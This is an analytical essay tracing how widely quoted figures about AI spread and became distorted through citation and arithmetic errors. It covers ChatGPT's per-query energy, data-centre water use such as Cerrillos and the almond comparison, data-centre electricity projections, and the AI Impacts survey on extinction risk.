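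By 2023 the post was 14 years old. Computers had become much more efficient since it was published, which would lower the figure, and Google had built language models into its search engine, which would raise it. Nobody outside Google could say which effect was larger.

### From dollars to watt-hours

In October 2023 Alex de Vries, a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam, combined the two figures in a commentary in the energy journal Joule. He repeated Hennessy's remark that an exchange could "likely cost 10 times more", added that a Google search "reportedly uses" 0.3 Wh, and took this as "suggesting an electricity consumption of approximately 3 Wh per LLM interaction". *From myth to metrics*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes the passage.

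Here the claim changed from one about money to one about electricity, and the passage doesn't justify the change. De Vries hedged the result and named his sources, which let others trace it later. But the 3 Wh is just Google's 0.3 Wh multiplied by Hennessy's ten, so citing it as evidence that a query uses ten times as much energy as a search is circular.

### The division behind 2.9 Wh

Most later texts give 2.9 Wh instead of 3, and this more exact-looking number has a different origin. De Vries also used Patel and Ahmad's estimate that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, to run ChatGPT. As Epoch AI explains, he converted that to electricity by assuming that the servers ran at maximum power, about 6.5 kW each:

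- energy per day: 3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564 MWh (564,000 kWh)
- requests per day: 13 million users × 15 responses = 195 million
- energy per request: 564 MWh ÷ 195 million ≈ 2.9 Wh

A company can do this sum with meter readings from its own chatbot, but Patel and Ahmad had none. They estimated the computing needed for one response and multiplied by the number of responses to get the number of servers. De Vries then divided by the same number of responses, which undid the multiplication. If Patel and Ahmad had assumed 26 million users, they would have estimated twice as many servers, and de Vries would still have got 2.9 Wh. The result depends only on Patel and Ahmad's assumption that a single response takes about 13 seconds of one chip's time.

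Some of those assumptions push the figure up. Patel and Ahmad assumed the servers were idle half the time, and their server count already allows for this. De Vries assumed that every server drew full power around the clock, even when idle. If the servers drew 70% of their maximum on average, as Epoch AI assumes for its own estimate, the result would be about 2.0 Wh. Cooling and other overhead, which the division leaves out, would add 10 to 20%.

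The length of the answer matters much more. The calculation assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, or about 1,500 words for every reply. Epoch AI's estimate assumed 500 tokens of output, which is still high, since the average in a large collection of chatbot conversations was under 270. If energy is roughly proportional to output, the same model on the same chips would use about 0.5 Wh for a 500-token answer at 70% power. Patel and Ahmad had asked readers to challenge their assumptions, saying only that they believed they were "in the correct ballpark".

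### Two guesses that agree

De Vries's paper contains two estimates, 3 Wh and 2.9 Wh, that share no inputs. Their agreement is less reason to trust the number than it normally would be, because both estimates could very easily have come out differently. Multiplying Google's 0.3 Wh per search by 1.8, the ratio of Patel and Ahmad's cost per query to Morgan Stanley's cost per search, gives about 0.5 Wh. The server calculation also gives about 0.5 Wh if the answers are shorter. The two methods therefore agree just as well at 0.5 Wh, using inputs that were at least as defensible in 2023.

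The two origins of the 3 Wh figure have also confused its critics. Epoch AI traces it to the server estimate, while Luccioni and colleagues and *From myth to metrics* trace it to Hennessy's remark. De Vries used both, so a reader who has seen only one account may mistake the other source for independent support.

The guess also seemed to gain support from a chart in *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry. The chart, whose only cited source is de Vries, lists ChatGPT's 2.9 Wh beside 3.96 Wh for BLOOM, an open language model. Researchers did measure BLOOM's energy use, but the figure is high because it comes from a 2022 research deployment that handled few requests and, according to Epoch AI, did not use batching.

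The last two bars show what a Google search would use with a chatbot built in: 6.9 Wh according to New Street Research and 8.9 Wh according to SemiAnalysis. The 8.9 Wh figure comes from the same estimate as the ChatGPT bar. Patel and Ahmad scaled up their ChatGPT servers to handle 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, and got about 513,000 servers, which would use 80 GWh a day at full power. Dividing 80 GWh by 27.6 billion searches gives 2.9 Wh. Getting 8.9 Wh requires dividing by 9 billion, the daily equivalent of Morgan Stanley's 3.3 trillion searches a year. The two bars therefore differ threefold because the server count is based on about three times as many searches as the count used to divide the energy. Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption* printed a chart adapted from the same paper, with a caption crediting "two different analyses"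 with the finding that AI would multiply a search's electricity use more than tenfold.

### How the institutions passed it on

The figures 0.3 and 2.9 Wh next appeared in *Electricity 2024*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. S&P Global wrote in its summary that a typical search uses 0.3 Wh and that ChatGPT requires 2.9 Wh. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the agency "estimates" both, which made the IEA appear to be the source of the figures, although they match de Vries's numbers exactly and his paper came out first.

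EPRI put the comparison among the key messages at the front of its May 2024 white paper, without a reference, and did not cite de Vries until page 16. It kept the word "estimated" but widened the subject from ChatGPT to "AI queries" in general. EPRI used the 2.9 Wh figure as an illustration and not in its forecasts. Its projection that data centres will take 4.6 to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030 rests on growth rates from market analysts and commissioned experts, so an error in the figure would not have shown up elsewhere in its results.

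The same month, Goldman Sachs' *AI is poised to drive 160% increase in data center power demand* (2024) opened with the claim that, "on average", a ChatGPT query needs nearly 10 times as much electricity as a Google search. It left out the earlier hedge, and "on average" suggests that someone had taken a sample. Further down, it credits the 2.9 Wh figure to the IEA.

In June the Malaysian newspaper The Star reported in *Power grab* (2024) that a chatbot uses up to ten times as much energy as a search, "going by recent reports by Goldman Sachs and" EPRI. Both reports' figures trace back to de Vries, EPRI's directly and Goldman Sachs's by way of the IEA, but an ordinary reader would see two respected institutions reaching the same result.

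Trindade Pereira (2025), writing for Euronews the following March, credited the number to EPRI alone and drew a larger conclusion from it. The article says that, with 9 billion searches a day, the switch would add nearly 10 TWh of demand a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kWh). Multiplying 9 billion × 2.9 Wh × 365 gives 9.5 TWh, but that is the total for the AI queries. The additional demand would be 8.5 TWh, because the searches they replace already use 0.3 Wh each. This mistake is small compared with the error in the 2.9 Wh figure, which the multiplication scales up to a national level of electricity use.

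According to *From myth to metrics*, the IEA's later reports *Electricity 2025* and *Energy and AI* avoid the ten-times figure. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that running all conventional internet searches as simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. But someone who sees the old figure attributed to EPRI or Goldman Sachs has no particular reason to check the IEA's current estimate.

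### A hundred news articles

Luccioni and colleagues measured how common the claim had become. They searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and sorted 100 articles published by 11 April 2025:

| What the article did | Articles |
|---|---|
| Gave 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53 |
| Gave another precise figure for ChatGPT queries, for example in households or light bulbs | 22 |
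| Gave only global figures for data centres | 11 |
| Discussed something else, such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek | 8 |
| Urged caution or called for transparency | 5 |

They suspect that most of the 22 other figures derive from the same 3 Wh. Together with the 53, these make up the 75% of articles that, in their words, relayed an estimate "without mentioning uncertainties or even citing the sources". That wording is too strong for at least one article, Trindade Pereira's, which they cite as their example of the 53. It gives no range, but it says that the figure "is estimated" and names EPRI as its source, although EPRI did not do the calculation.

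The sample covers only what one search phrase returned on one news service, so it can't show how often the claim appears in coverage of AI generally. A single member of the team also did the sorting. Still, someone looking for news about how much energy ChatGPT uses had a better than even chance of meeting the 3 Wh or ten-times claim, and a one in twenty chance of meeting a warning.

Science Feedback found that few of the many social media posts about energy per query cited any source. One post it checked, which compared a year of ChatGPT use to a flight from New York to Paris, included a caveat that its calculation was imperfect. The fact-checkers pointed out that such a caveat is easily lost when people share only the comparison.

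### What citation research adds

The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied the same process in medicine in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009). He examined the belief that the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Beta amyloid is the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg gathered all the English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped which of them cited which.

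The map had 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 citation paths supporting the belief. A path is any chain of citations that leads from one paper back to another. There are so many because every new review that cites earlier reviews extends all of their paths. A reader who follows the references keeps finding support, but the reviews add no experiments to the few at the ends of the paths.

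Greenberg found that authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or refuted the belief. Papers with no data on the question made the supporting literature look much bigger, which he called amplification. Some authors also cited hypotheses as if they were facts, one form of what he called invention. The same distortions appeared in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify requests for money.

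Amplification describes the ten-times claim well. The IEA, EPRI and Goldman Sachs added no data, and The Star's article already had two citation paths back to one commentary. Citation also turned a hypothesis into a stated fact when de Vries's "suggesting" became Goldman Sachs's "needs". Neglect of contrary evidence fits less well, at least for 2024, because outsiders had published little that contradicted the figure. Epoch AI did not publish its 0.3 Wh estimate until February 2025. Greenberg studied a single belief, so his numbers show how far the process can go but not how often it happens.

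### The same process in AI's favour

A figure favorable to AI gained authority in a similar way. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) wrote that "research shows" AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, through wider use of proven applications. It compared this reduction to the annual emissions of the European Union. BCG repeated the range in 2023, in a report that Google commissioned.

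Luccioni and colleagues looked for the calculation behind the estimate and did not find it. BCG said only that the estimate draws on its experience with clients who used AI to improve their operations. The 2023 report describes the kinds of project in more detail, but doesn't show how savings from individual projects add up to a share of global emissions.

The estimate is hard to make because it needs a baseline. When a company trims its fuel use with AI, the emissions it saves can only be measured against what it would have emitted otherwise. The estimate also has to allow for rebound, in which people use a process more because it has become cheaper. BCG's clients are companies that chose to pay for such projects, so they are a poor sample of the world's farms, power stations and homes.

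Later texts supplied the authority that the calculation lacked. A 2022 headline attributed the range to a "study", and a 2023 headline began "Google says". A review of AI in healthcare also repeated the figure. The popular version is now that AI can cut emissions by "up to 10%", which leaves out the lower end of the range and the condition that proven technology is scaled up.

BCG advises companies on adopting AI and Google sells it, so both benefit from a high number. De Vries had no comparable stake in his. More importantly, he published his inputs, so anyone can replace 2,000 tokens with 500 and recalculate the 2.9 Wh. The 5 to 10% has no published inputs to change, so critics can call it unfounded but can't say whether the true potential is 1%, 10% or more. That probably helps keep it in circulation, since no better-known number has replaced it.

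### Estimates taken from chatbots

Since 2023, estimates generated by language models have also entered the chain. In August 2026 the Global Footprint Network, an environmental organisation that calculates how fast humanity uses natural resources, published *Digging Deeper*, a note on how much electricity its own use of AI consumes. *Digging Deeper* states at the start that the organisation generated its estimates with several large language models and then doubled them to account for training. The organisation is unusually open about this and invites corrections.

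The doubling has no source, though it may be about right. It would turn 0.3 Wh into 0.6 Wh, which is what Epoch AI's guide gives once it includes a share of development. Asking several chatbots is the weaker part of the method. The Network reports that they gave 0.24 Wh for Gemini and 0.3 to 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT and Claude, which are the figures published by Google, Epoch AI and Altman. Models that repeat the same few publications will give similar answers whether or not the publications are right, much as The Star's two institutions did.

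The Network also reprints a chatbot's long answer to its question about how to reconcile these figures with de Vries's paper. Much of the answer is good. It shows 564 MWh divided by 195 million requests, explains why the assumptions were too high, and gives the result as "at most 2.9 Wh per request". EPRI and Goldman Sachs had not mentioned that this was an upper limit.

But the answer also contains numbers that nobody had estimated. It recommends "0.3–0.7 Wh" for an ordinary query. Several sources support the 0.3, but none supports the 0.7. The closest figure the answer cites is 0.60, the top of the middle half of the simulated results from Oviedo and colleagues. It also gives 10 to 40 Wh or more for long "agentic" tasks. The 40 apparently comes from Epoch AI's estimate for pasting about 200 pages of text into GPT-4o, which is a different activity. Hausfather's logs of a coding agent from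 the same month imply about 150 Wh per prompt. A writer who takes either range from the note can now cite an environmental organisation for it.

The Network concluded that the answer generally supported its working assumption of 2 kWh a month. The scenarios in the answer range from 0.09 kWh a month for ten ordinary prompts a day to 12 kWh for a hundred reasoning prompts a day, so they would have supported almost any assumption.

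On its first page, the Network cites de Vries's 2023 paper, whose figure is roughly ten times higher, as a sign that the chatbots may be biased towards low estimates. In the answer reprinted five pages later, a chatbot advises against using that paper as the best estimate for an ordinary query.

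## Errors of unit, comparison and scale

A single writer can produce a bad figure, without any chain of citations, by getting a simple operation wrong: converting a quantity into another unit, comparing it with something familiar, or multiplying it to get a total.

### Litres and cubic metres in Cerrillos

In *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao tells the story of a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Activists had combed through the 347 pages of Google's environmental filing and found that the building could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. The book said this was more than a thousand times as much water as everyone in Cerrillos used. Its endnotes give the sum:

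- data centre: 169 litres × 31,536,000 seconds in a year = 5,329,584,000 litres
- people of Cerrillos in 2019: 5,097,946 litres
- 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045

The book's figure for residents' water use came from a Chilean government document in which officials had mislabelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the people of Cerrillos used 1,000 times as much water as the book said.

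Masley (2025) worked this out in November, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, without having seen the document. The 5,097,946 litres, divided among 88,000 people over 365 days, comes to about 0.16 litres a day each, which is less than a glass and less than a tenth of what an adult must drink to stay alive. The claim also implied that one building would use as much water as about 90 million people, over four times the population of Chile. By then the book had nearly 1,000 reviews on Amazon and Hao had repeated the comparison in an interview, but Masley knew of nobody else who had questioned it.

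On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction, thanking Masley and taking responsibility for not checking whether the document's numbers made sense. The corrected calculation is 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 = 1.045. The book now says the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

### Permitted use and likely use

Masley puts the ratio at 0.22, not 1.045, and calls the book's original number 4,500 times too high. The unit error explains a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of about 4.5 arises because Masley uses the amount of water Google would probably have drawn, while Hao uses the most its permit would have allowed.

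Masley estimated the likely amount from Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had a permit for the same maximum and used about 20% of it. He rounded this up to 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day for Chile and calculated that this was 3% of the water sold by the utility that serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighbouring areas. Three per cent of those people is 19,500, or 22% of the population of Cerrillos, which is apparently where the 0.22 comes from. However, 3.8 million litres a day is 1,387 million litres a year, not the 1,767 million he gives. With that fixed, his method gives about 0.19. Dividing by the corrected figure for Cerrillos itself gives 0.27.

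Hao kept the maximum for two reasons. Researchers have not agreed on how much to deduct from a permit, so any discount would be speculation. Operators can also ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, for 48% more at three existing data centres, citing hotter weather.

Masley has the better argument about annual use, because Hao's calculation assumes the data centre draws its maximum all year, and data centres do not run that way. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin that requested 700,000 gallons a day for its peak and uses 23,000 on average, about a thirtieth. But the maximum is the right number for the hottest day. At 169 litres a second, the building would take 14.6 million litres that day. The people of Cerrillos use 14.0 million on an average day, so the utility would have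 to be able to supply roughly that much extra water. WIRED notes that Google halted the project in 2024 after a court told the company to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer.

### "Consume" and "use"

Hao's second correction concerns AI's water use worldwide. The book had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. The figure comes from Li and colleagues' projection of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres. The book converted this to gallons correctly, but the projection is for water withdrawal. The next sentence of their paper gives projected consumption as 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres (100 to 158 billion gallons), an eleventh as much.

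The book's claim also directly followed a remark that data centres need drinking water, so readers could easily assume that all 1.7 trillion gallons were drinkable. Masley puts the drinking water at 1.5% of the total in one calculation and 3% in another. Hao replaced "consume" with "use", described the water as "predominantly fresh water", and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. The new wording is accurate, but "use" is a weak fix because many readers will still think the water is gone, and the paragraph does not give the smaller figure.

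The projection also depends on an assumption about electricity that neither version of the book mentions. Li and colleagues multiplied their water rates by 85 to 134 TWh, a range for AI's electricity use in 2027. The range comes from a 2023 commentary by Alex de Vries, which is also the source of the figure of 3 Wh per query. De Vries assumed that 1.5 million AI servers, the number Nvidia would sell in a year if its production grew as expected, would all run at full power all year. Li and colleagues treated this range as the lower of the estimates available to them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

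Fact-checkers make unit errors too. CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026) says data centres could need "697 to 1.45 billion" more gallons of peak capacity a day. Its source, Han and colleagues, gives 697 million to 1,451 million. Few people will believe a range that starts at 697 gallons, so the error does little harm. Readers of *Empire of AI* had no such clue in the main text, which gave only the ratio. The impossible number of litres was in the endnotes.

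### Almonds

On 1 September 2026, Sam Altman said on the Sources podcast that growing one California almond takes as much water as 38,000 ChatGPT queries. He was answering claims that a query uses as much water as hours of showering. He said he was quoting from memory and that the number might be wrong, but close. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water* quotes this caveat in the text but not in the headline.

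The number can be reconstructed by dividing the water footprint of a California almond by Altman's 2025 figure of 0.32 mL per query. One published estimate puts that footprint at 3.2 gallons (12 litres), averaged over 2004 to 2015, which gives 37,500 queries per almond.

Altman described this as "total true water accounting", covering more than one data centre. The almond figure fits that description, because its 12 litres include rain, irrigation and the water needed to dilute polluted run-off. The query figure probably does not, since its 0.32 mL seems to leave out the water used by power plants. Adding that water at the average US rate would bring the query to about 1.4 mL.

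Estimates of the water needed to grow one almond also differ. *The California Drought*, an analysis by the water research organisation Pacific Institute, gives 1.6 to 1.7 gallons, or about 6.2 litres. Kanchwala, in *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use*, uses a 2019 estimate of 3.56 litres and calculates that one almond takes as much water as about 11,000 ChatGPT queries.

| Water for one almond | Queries at 0.32 mL each | Queries at 1.4 mL each |
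|---|---|---|
| 12 L | 37,500 | 8,600 |
| 6.2 L | 19,400 | 4,400 |
| 3.56 L | 11,100 | 2,500 |

PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False and thought 1,000 to 10,000 queries more likely, according to Van Zandt (2026), in *Daily Vetted Fact Checks for 09/09/2026*. The figures in the right-hand column fall within that range. So Altman's ratio is probably 4 to 15 times too high, but his point about an ordinary question holds, since matching an almond still takes thousands of them.

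The almond comparison does not hold for every kind of prompt. Hausfather estimated that a coding agent uses about 150 Wh per prompt. At the same water rates, that is roughly 0.6 litres, so about 20 such prompts would use as much water as it takes to grow one almond (12 litres). Shaolei Ren told CalMatters that a data centre's water use depends on too many things for any one convenient statistic to capture, including the location, the weather, the cooling system and the length of the answer. Michael Kiparsky, who directs a water institute at the University of California, Berkeley, added that nobody has published data for California.

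In the same interview Altman said that a very large modern data centre uses about as much water as an office building does for its sinks and toilets. This may be true of a data centre whose cooling system evaporates no water, but it is far from true of the largest ones that use evaporative cooling. WIRED reports that Google's Iowa data centre, which used more water than any of its others, consumed about 2.7 million gallons (10 million litres) a day in 2024. If an office worker uses 50 litres a day, that would supply 200,000 workers. Dry cooling saves water at the data centre but takes more electricity, so more water is consumed at any power plant that is cooled with water.

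### What a national share hides

The almond is an odd benchmark for harmless water use. Reporters vilified almonds during California's drought in the 2010s, usually citing a gallon of water per nut. The Pacific Institute found that figure somewhat low, but also said it was too simplistic to judge a crop by the water needed for one item. It was more worried about where the orchards were spreading, because some local wells were drying up.

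National comparisons of water use can hide local shortages. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote in November 2025 that data centres use less water than America's golf courses. That is correct by a wide margin. WIRED gives a figure of 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day for each of 16,000 courses, which comes to at least 584 billion gallons a year. Data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to a study that CalMatters cites. But these totals don't show whether a town has enough water for a data centre. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that AI's water use is not a nationwide crisis, but that building data centres in places already short of water will be "a big problem".

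The area a writer picks for comparison can make the same figure look large or small. In Cerrillos, Google's maximum of 169 litres a second equals 105% of what the municipality's residents use, but about 10% of what the utility sells across its whole service area. Both percentages are correct, but a writer who gives only one largely determines whether the reader will be alarmed.

Comparing withdrawals can also make a data centre look less demanding than it is. Homes evaporate only 5 to 15% of the water they take and send most of the rest down the drain, and a utility can treat that water and return it to a river. Data centres evaporate 70 to 90%, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. A data centre that withdraws as much water as a town's homes therefore removes about 5 to 18 times as much from the area for good.

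Farms are also a poor comparison because irrigation water is mostly untreated, whereas data centres often take drinking water from the public supply. On the hottest days they therefore compete with households for treatment plants, pumps and mains. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* estimates that the new capacity would cost 7 to 58 billion dollars. The sum is far less than the 1.3 to 3.4 trillion dollars that US water systems already lack, but it falls on the few communities that host the buildings. Companies sometimes pay, and Han and colleagues mention one that pledged up to 400 million dollars for a local water system so that it could use evaporative cooling, which cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35% at the summer peak.

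A fair comparison also has to count the same things on both sides. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote a recent estimate of data centres' water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks the water used by power plants should not be attributed to data centres, because people seldom count that water for other industries. He thought each proposed building needs its own assessment, and did not conclude that the problem is small. Time periods have to match as well. CalMatters compares the 150 billion gallons that large data centres could use from 2025 to 2030 with what 4.6 million American households use in one year. Fewer than a million households would use that much over the whole period.

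### From one prompt to a whole university

Multiplying the median use per prompt by the number of prompts gives too low a total, as the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues showed. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Lies About ChatGPT Are Growing Bolder* multiplied Altman's 0.000085 gallons per message by a billion messages a day and got 85,000 gallons a day for all of ChatGPT. That total is too low if Altman's "average" was a median.

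To see how far off such a total can be, suppose an office's staff send 100 prompts in a day.

- 90 are short questions at 0.3 Wh each: 27 Wh
- 10 are long problems at 4 Wh each: 40 Wh
- one of the 100 also starts an agent, which calls the model 12 more times at 3 Wh a call because it rereads a long document each time: 36 Wh
- in all: 103 Wh

The office manager knows that a typical prompt uses 0.3 Wh, multiplies that by 100 and reports 30 Wh. The true total is 3.4 times higher because ten long prompts used 60% of the energy spent on direct answers, and the manager didn't count the agent's 12 calls.

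Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, found a gap of the same size in a model of an Australian university with 20,000 students. They simulated six kinds of request on several plausible designs of large model. The mean request used 0.26 Wh for general chat and 5.46 Wh for deep problem solving. Over all requests the median was 0.297 Wh, close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the mean was 0.797 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests took 57.8% of the energy. Their results for a year of present-day use allow the shortfall to be split into steps:

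| What the sum includes | Sum | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Visible prompts × median | 17.17 million × 0.297 Wh | 5.1 MWh |
| All calls to the model × median | 19.38 million × 0.297 Wh | 5.8 MWh |
| All calls to the model × mean | 19.38 million × 0.797 Wh | 15.4 MWh |
| Full model, with the heavier work that agents do | | 17.3 MWh |

Most of the 3.4-fold shortfall comes from using the median instead of the mean. Extra calls matter less at present, because the model has only 1.13 calls per visible prompt. In the 2030 scenario, there are 2.17 calls per visible prompt and many carry long documents, so the shortfall grows to about 15-fold.

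The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Garland and Heneghan had no measurements of what university staff and students ask. They assumed that general chat makes up only 20 to 40% of requests and that reasoning tasks of both kinds make up 14 to 35%. Oviedo and colleagues simulated fewer long requests, and their mean was about 1.8 times the median, compared with 2.7 times here. The 57.8% figure also combines model designs of very different sizes. Some requests are in the top tenth partly because a bigger model answered them, so a university that uses one model would probably find a somewhat smaller share.

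The error also matters less for some purposes than for others. In November 2026 Elizabeth Dunn and Jiaying Zhao wrote in the Washington Post that asking a chatbot 100 questions is roughly like heating a burrito. Garland and Heneghan object that 100 requests drawn from their mixture would take 79.7 Wh, not the 29.7 Wh calculated from the median. That is true of their mixture, but by their own figures 100 ordinary chat questions would take about 26 Wh, so the comparison is fair for someone who only chats. Even the university's 17.3 MWh is less electricity than two average American homes use in a year, and the emissions are about 0.1% of what Australian universities typically report for their purchases and other indirect sources. A university needs the right multiplier for its accounts, but present-day use is not a large load even after the correction.

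### Scenarios read as forecasts

Totals for future years can mislead when a scenario is presented as a forecast. A scenario gives the result of a set of assumptions, while a forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen. Garland and Heneghan write in their summary that the university's demand "is projected to increase" from 17.3 MWh to as much as 287.4 MWh by 2030, but in the body they call the 2030 case a stress test. It assumes heavy use of agents and no improvement in efficiency. If systems became 8 times as efficient, the same work would take 35.9 MWh, and at 20 times it would take 14.4 MWh, less than today. Oviedo and colleagues consider gains in that range possible on a similar timescale.

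The best-known range for US data centre electricity use comes from a report that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory prepared for the Department of Energy in December 2024. Data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The report's range for 2028 is 325 to 580 TWh, or 6.7 to 12%, depending mainly on how many AI chips companies buy, how hard they run them and how they cool them. People often quote only the 12%, as if it were a firm forecast, and a company that wants to sound reassuring can quote only the 6.7%. Quoting either end alone hides the uncertainty, since the gap between them is 255 TWh, more than all US data centres used in 2023. Both percentages cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run payrolls, not just AI.

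Such totals have been far too high before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes, under the headline "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming", that the internet already used 8% of US electricity. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Investment analysts and politicians repeated the claim. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. In 2010 data centres used around 2% of US electricity.

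This episode differs from today's projections, although critics of those projections like to cite it. Huber and Mills badly overestimated electricity use in their own year, before they projected anything. The 2024 report starts from shipments of servers and chips, which analysts track fairly well, and its main uncertainty is about the future. Forecasters have also underestimated growth. In 2016 the laboratory that produced the 2024 report expected US data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014, because efficiency had been keeping pace with demand. By its later count, they had passed that level by 2018 and were using more than twice as much by 2023.

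## Risk figures from expert surveys: the ten percent chance of extinction

The best-known figure about AI's dangers is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The figure reflects only how a particular group answered a particular question, and most people who repeat it mention neither.

### Three questions from 2022

The figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the summer of 2022 it emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, a 17% response rate. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports the results of three questions that mention extinction.

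For the outcomes question, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. They divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. Of the 559 people who answered, 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it 0%.

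AI Impacts also asked random groups of respondents one of two more direct questions. Some estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median of their 149 answers was 5%. Others estimated how likely the same outcome is with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the median of their 162 answers was 10%.

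Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the control question should have received the lower probability. AI Impacts suggests that it received the higher one either by chance, since different people answered the two questions, or because of the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a general one. The same reversal appeared in 2023 with far more respondents, so chance is a poor explanation.

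### How the three became one

Early in 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk on the dangers of AI. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers put the chance of humanity dying out "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He was citing the control question, but left out that 162 people had answered it and that it also covered disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. Harris then asked whether the audience would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

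The New York Times essay that followed on 24 March restored one condition and muddled others. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, mentioned disempowerment in brackets and wrote "half of those surveyed" instead of half of all researchers. But they combined three things that do not belong together:

- "over 700" people, which is everyone who responded to any part of the survey
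- the outcome described in the extinction question, which had a median of 5%
- "half" at 10% or more, which comes from the control question or, roughly, from the outcomes question

They also described the respondents as "researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", although AI Impacts had selected people because they had published at two conferences, regardless of where they worked.

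In an NBC interview transcribed in *Video Link*, the presenter Lester Holt gave a more careful version, citing Raskin for the claim that "nearly half" of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This wording matches the outcomes question almost exactly but omits its assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

In April the physicist Max Tegmark made the claim in Time. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and later in the article wrote half of "all" AI researchers. He linked to the survey but left out the response rate and the word "disempowerment". Futurism quoted Tegmark's sentence unchanged. In May the Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* referred to the AI researchers that Harris and Raskin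 "spoke to", as if the two had carried out the survey themselves.

### "Only 4% answered"

Critics soon countered that only about 4% of the researchers had answered. The arithmetic is correct, since 162 of 4,271 is 3.8%, but this calculation treats everyone who never saw the control question as if they had refused to answer it. AI Impacts showed most questions, including this one, to a random subset of respondents so that it could ask more questions without lengthening the survey. A random subset is representative of all respondents, but with more chance error. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 8 percentage points either way.

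The critics' calculation would make the 2023 survey look even worse, with a response rate of 3.3%, because about 20,000 researchers received an invitation and 661 answered the control question. Yet AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 95% of participants answered some version of the extinction question.

The 17% response rate is a better reason for doubt. If researchers who see a risk of 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, the 48% among respondents would correspond to about 32% of the people invited. Dropouts add to the uncertainty, because only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 finished the survey. If everyone who did not answer the outcomes question would have given less than 10%, the 48% would fall to 36%. The *FAQ* dismisses the worry about dropouts because 95% of respondents finished, but that figure is from 2023.

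AI Impacts has several responses to the criticism that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, and AI Impacts described the 2022 survey on its opening page as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". In 2023 it paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. It also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and so had no strong reason to seek out such a survey. Their median estimate was also 5%.

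That is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the claim about what half of researchers believe, because the share of researchers who answer above 10% can change while the median stays at 5%. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

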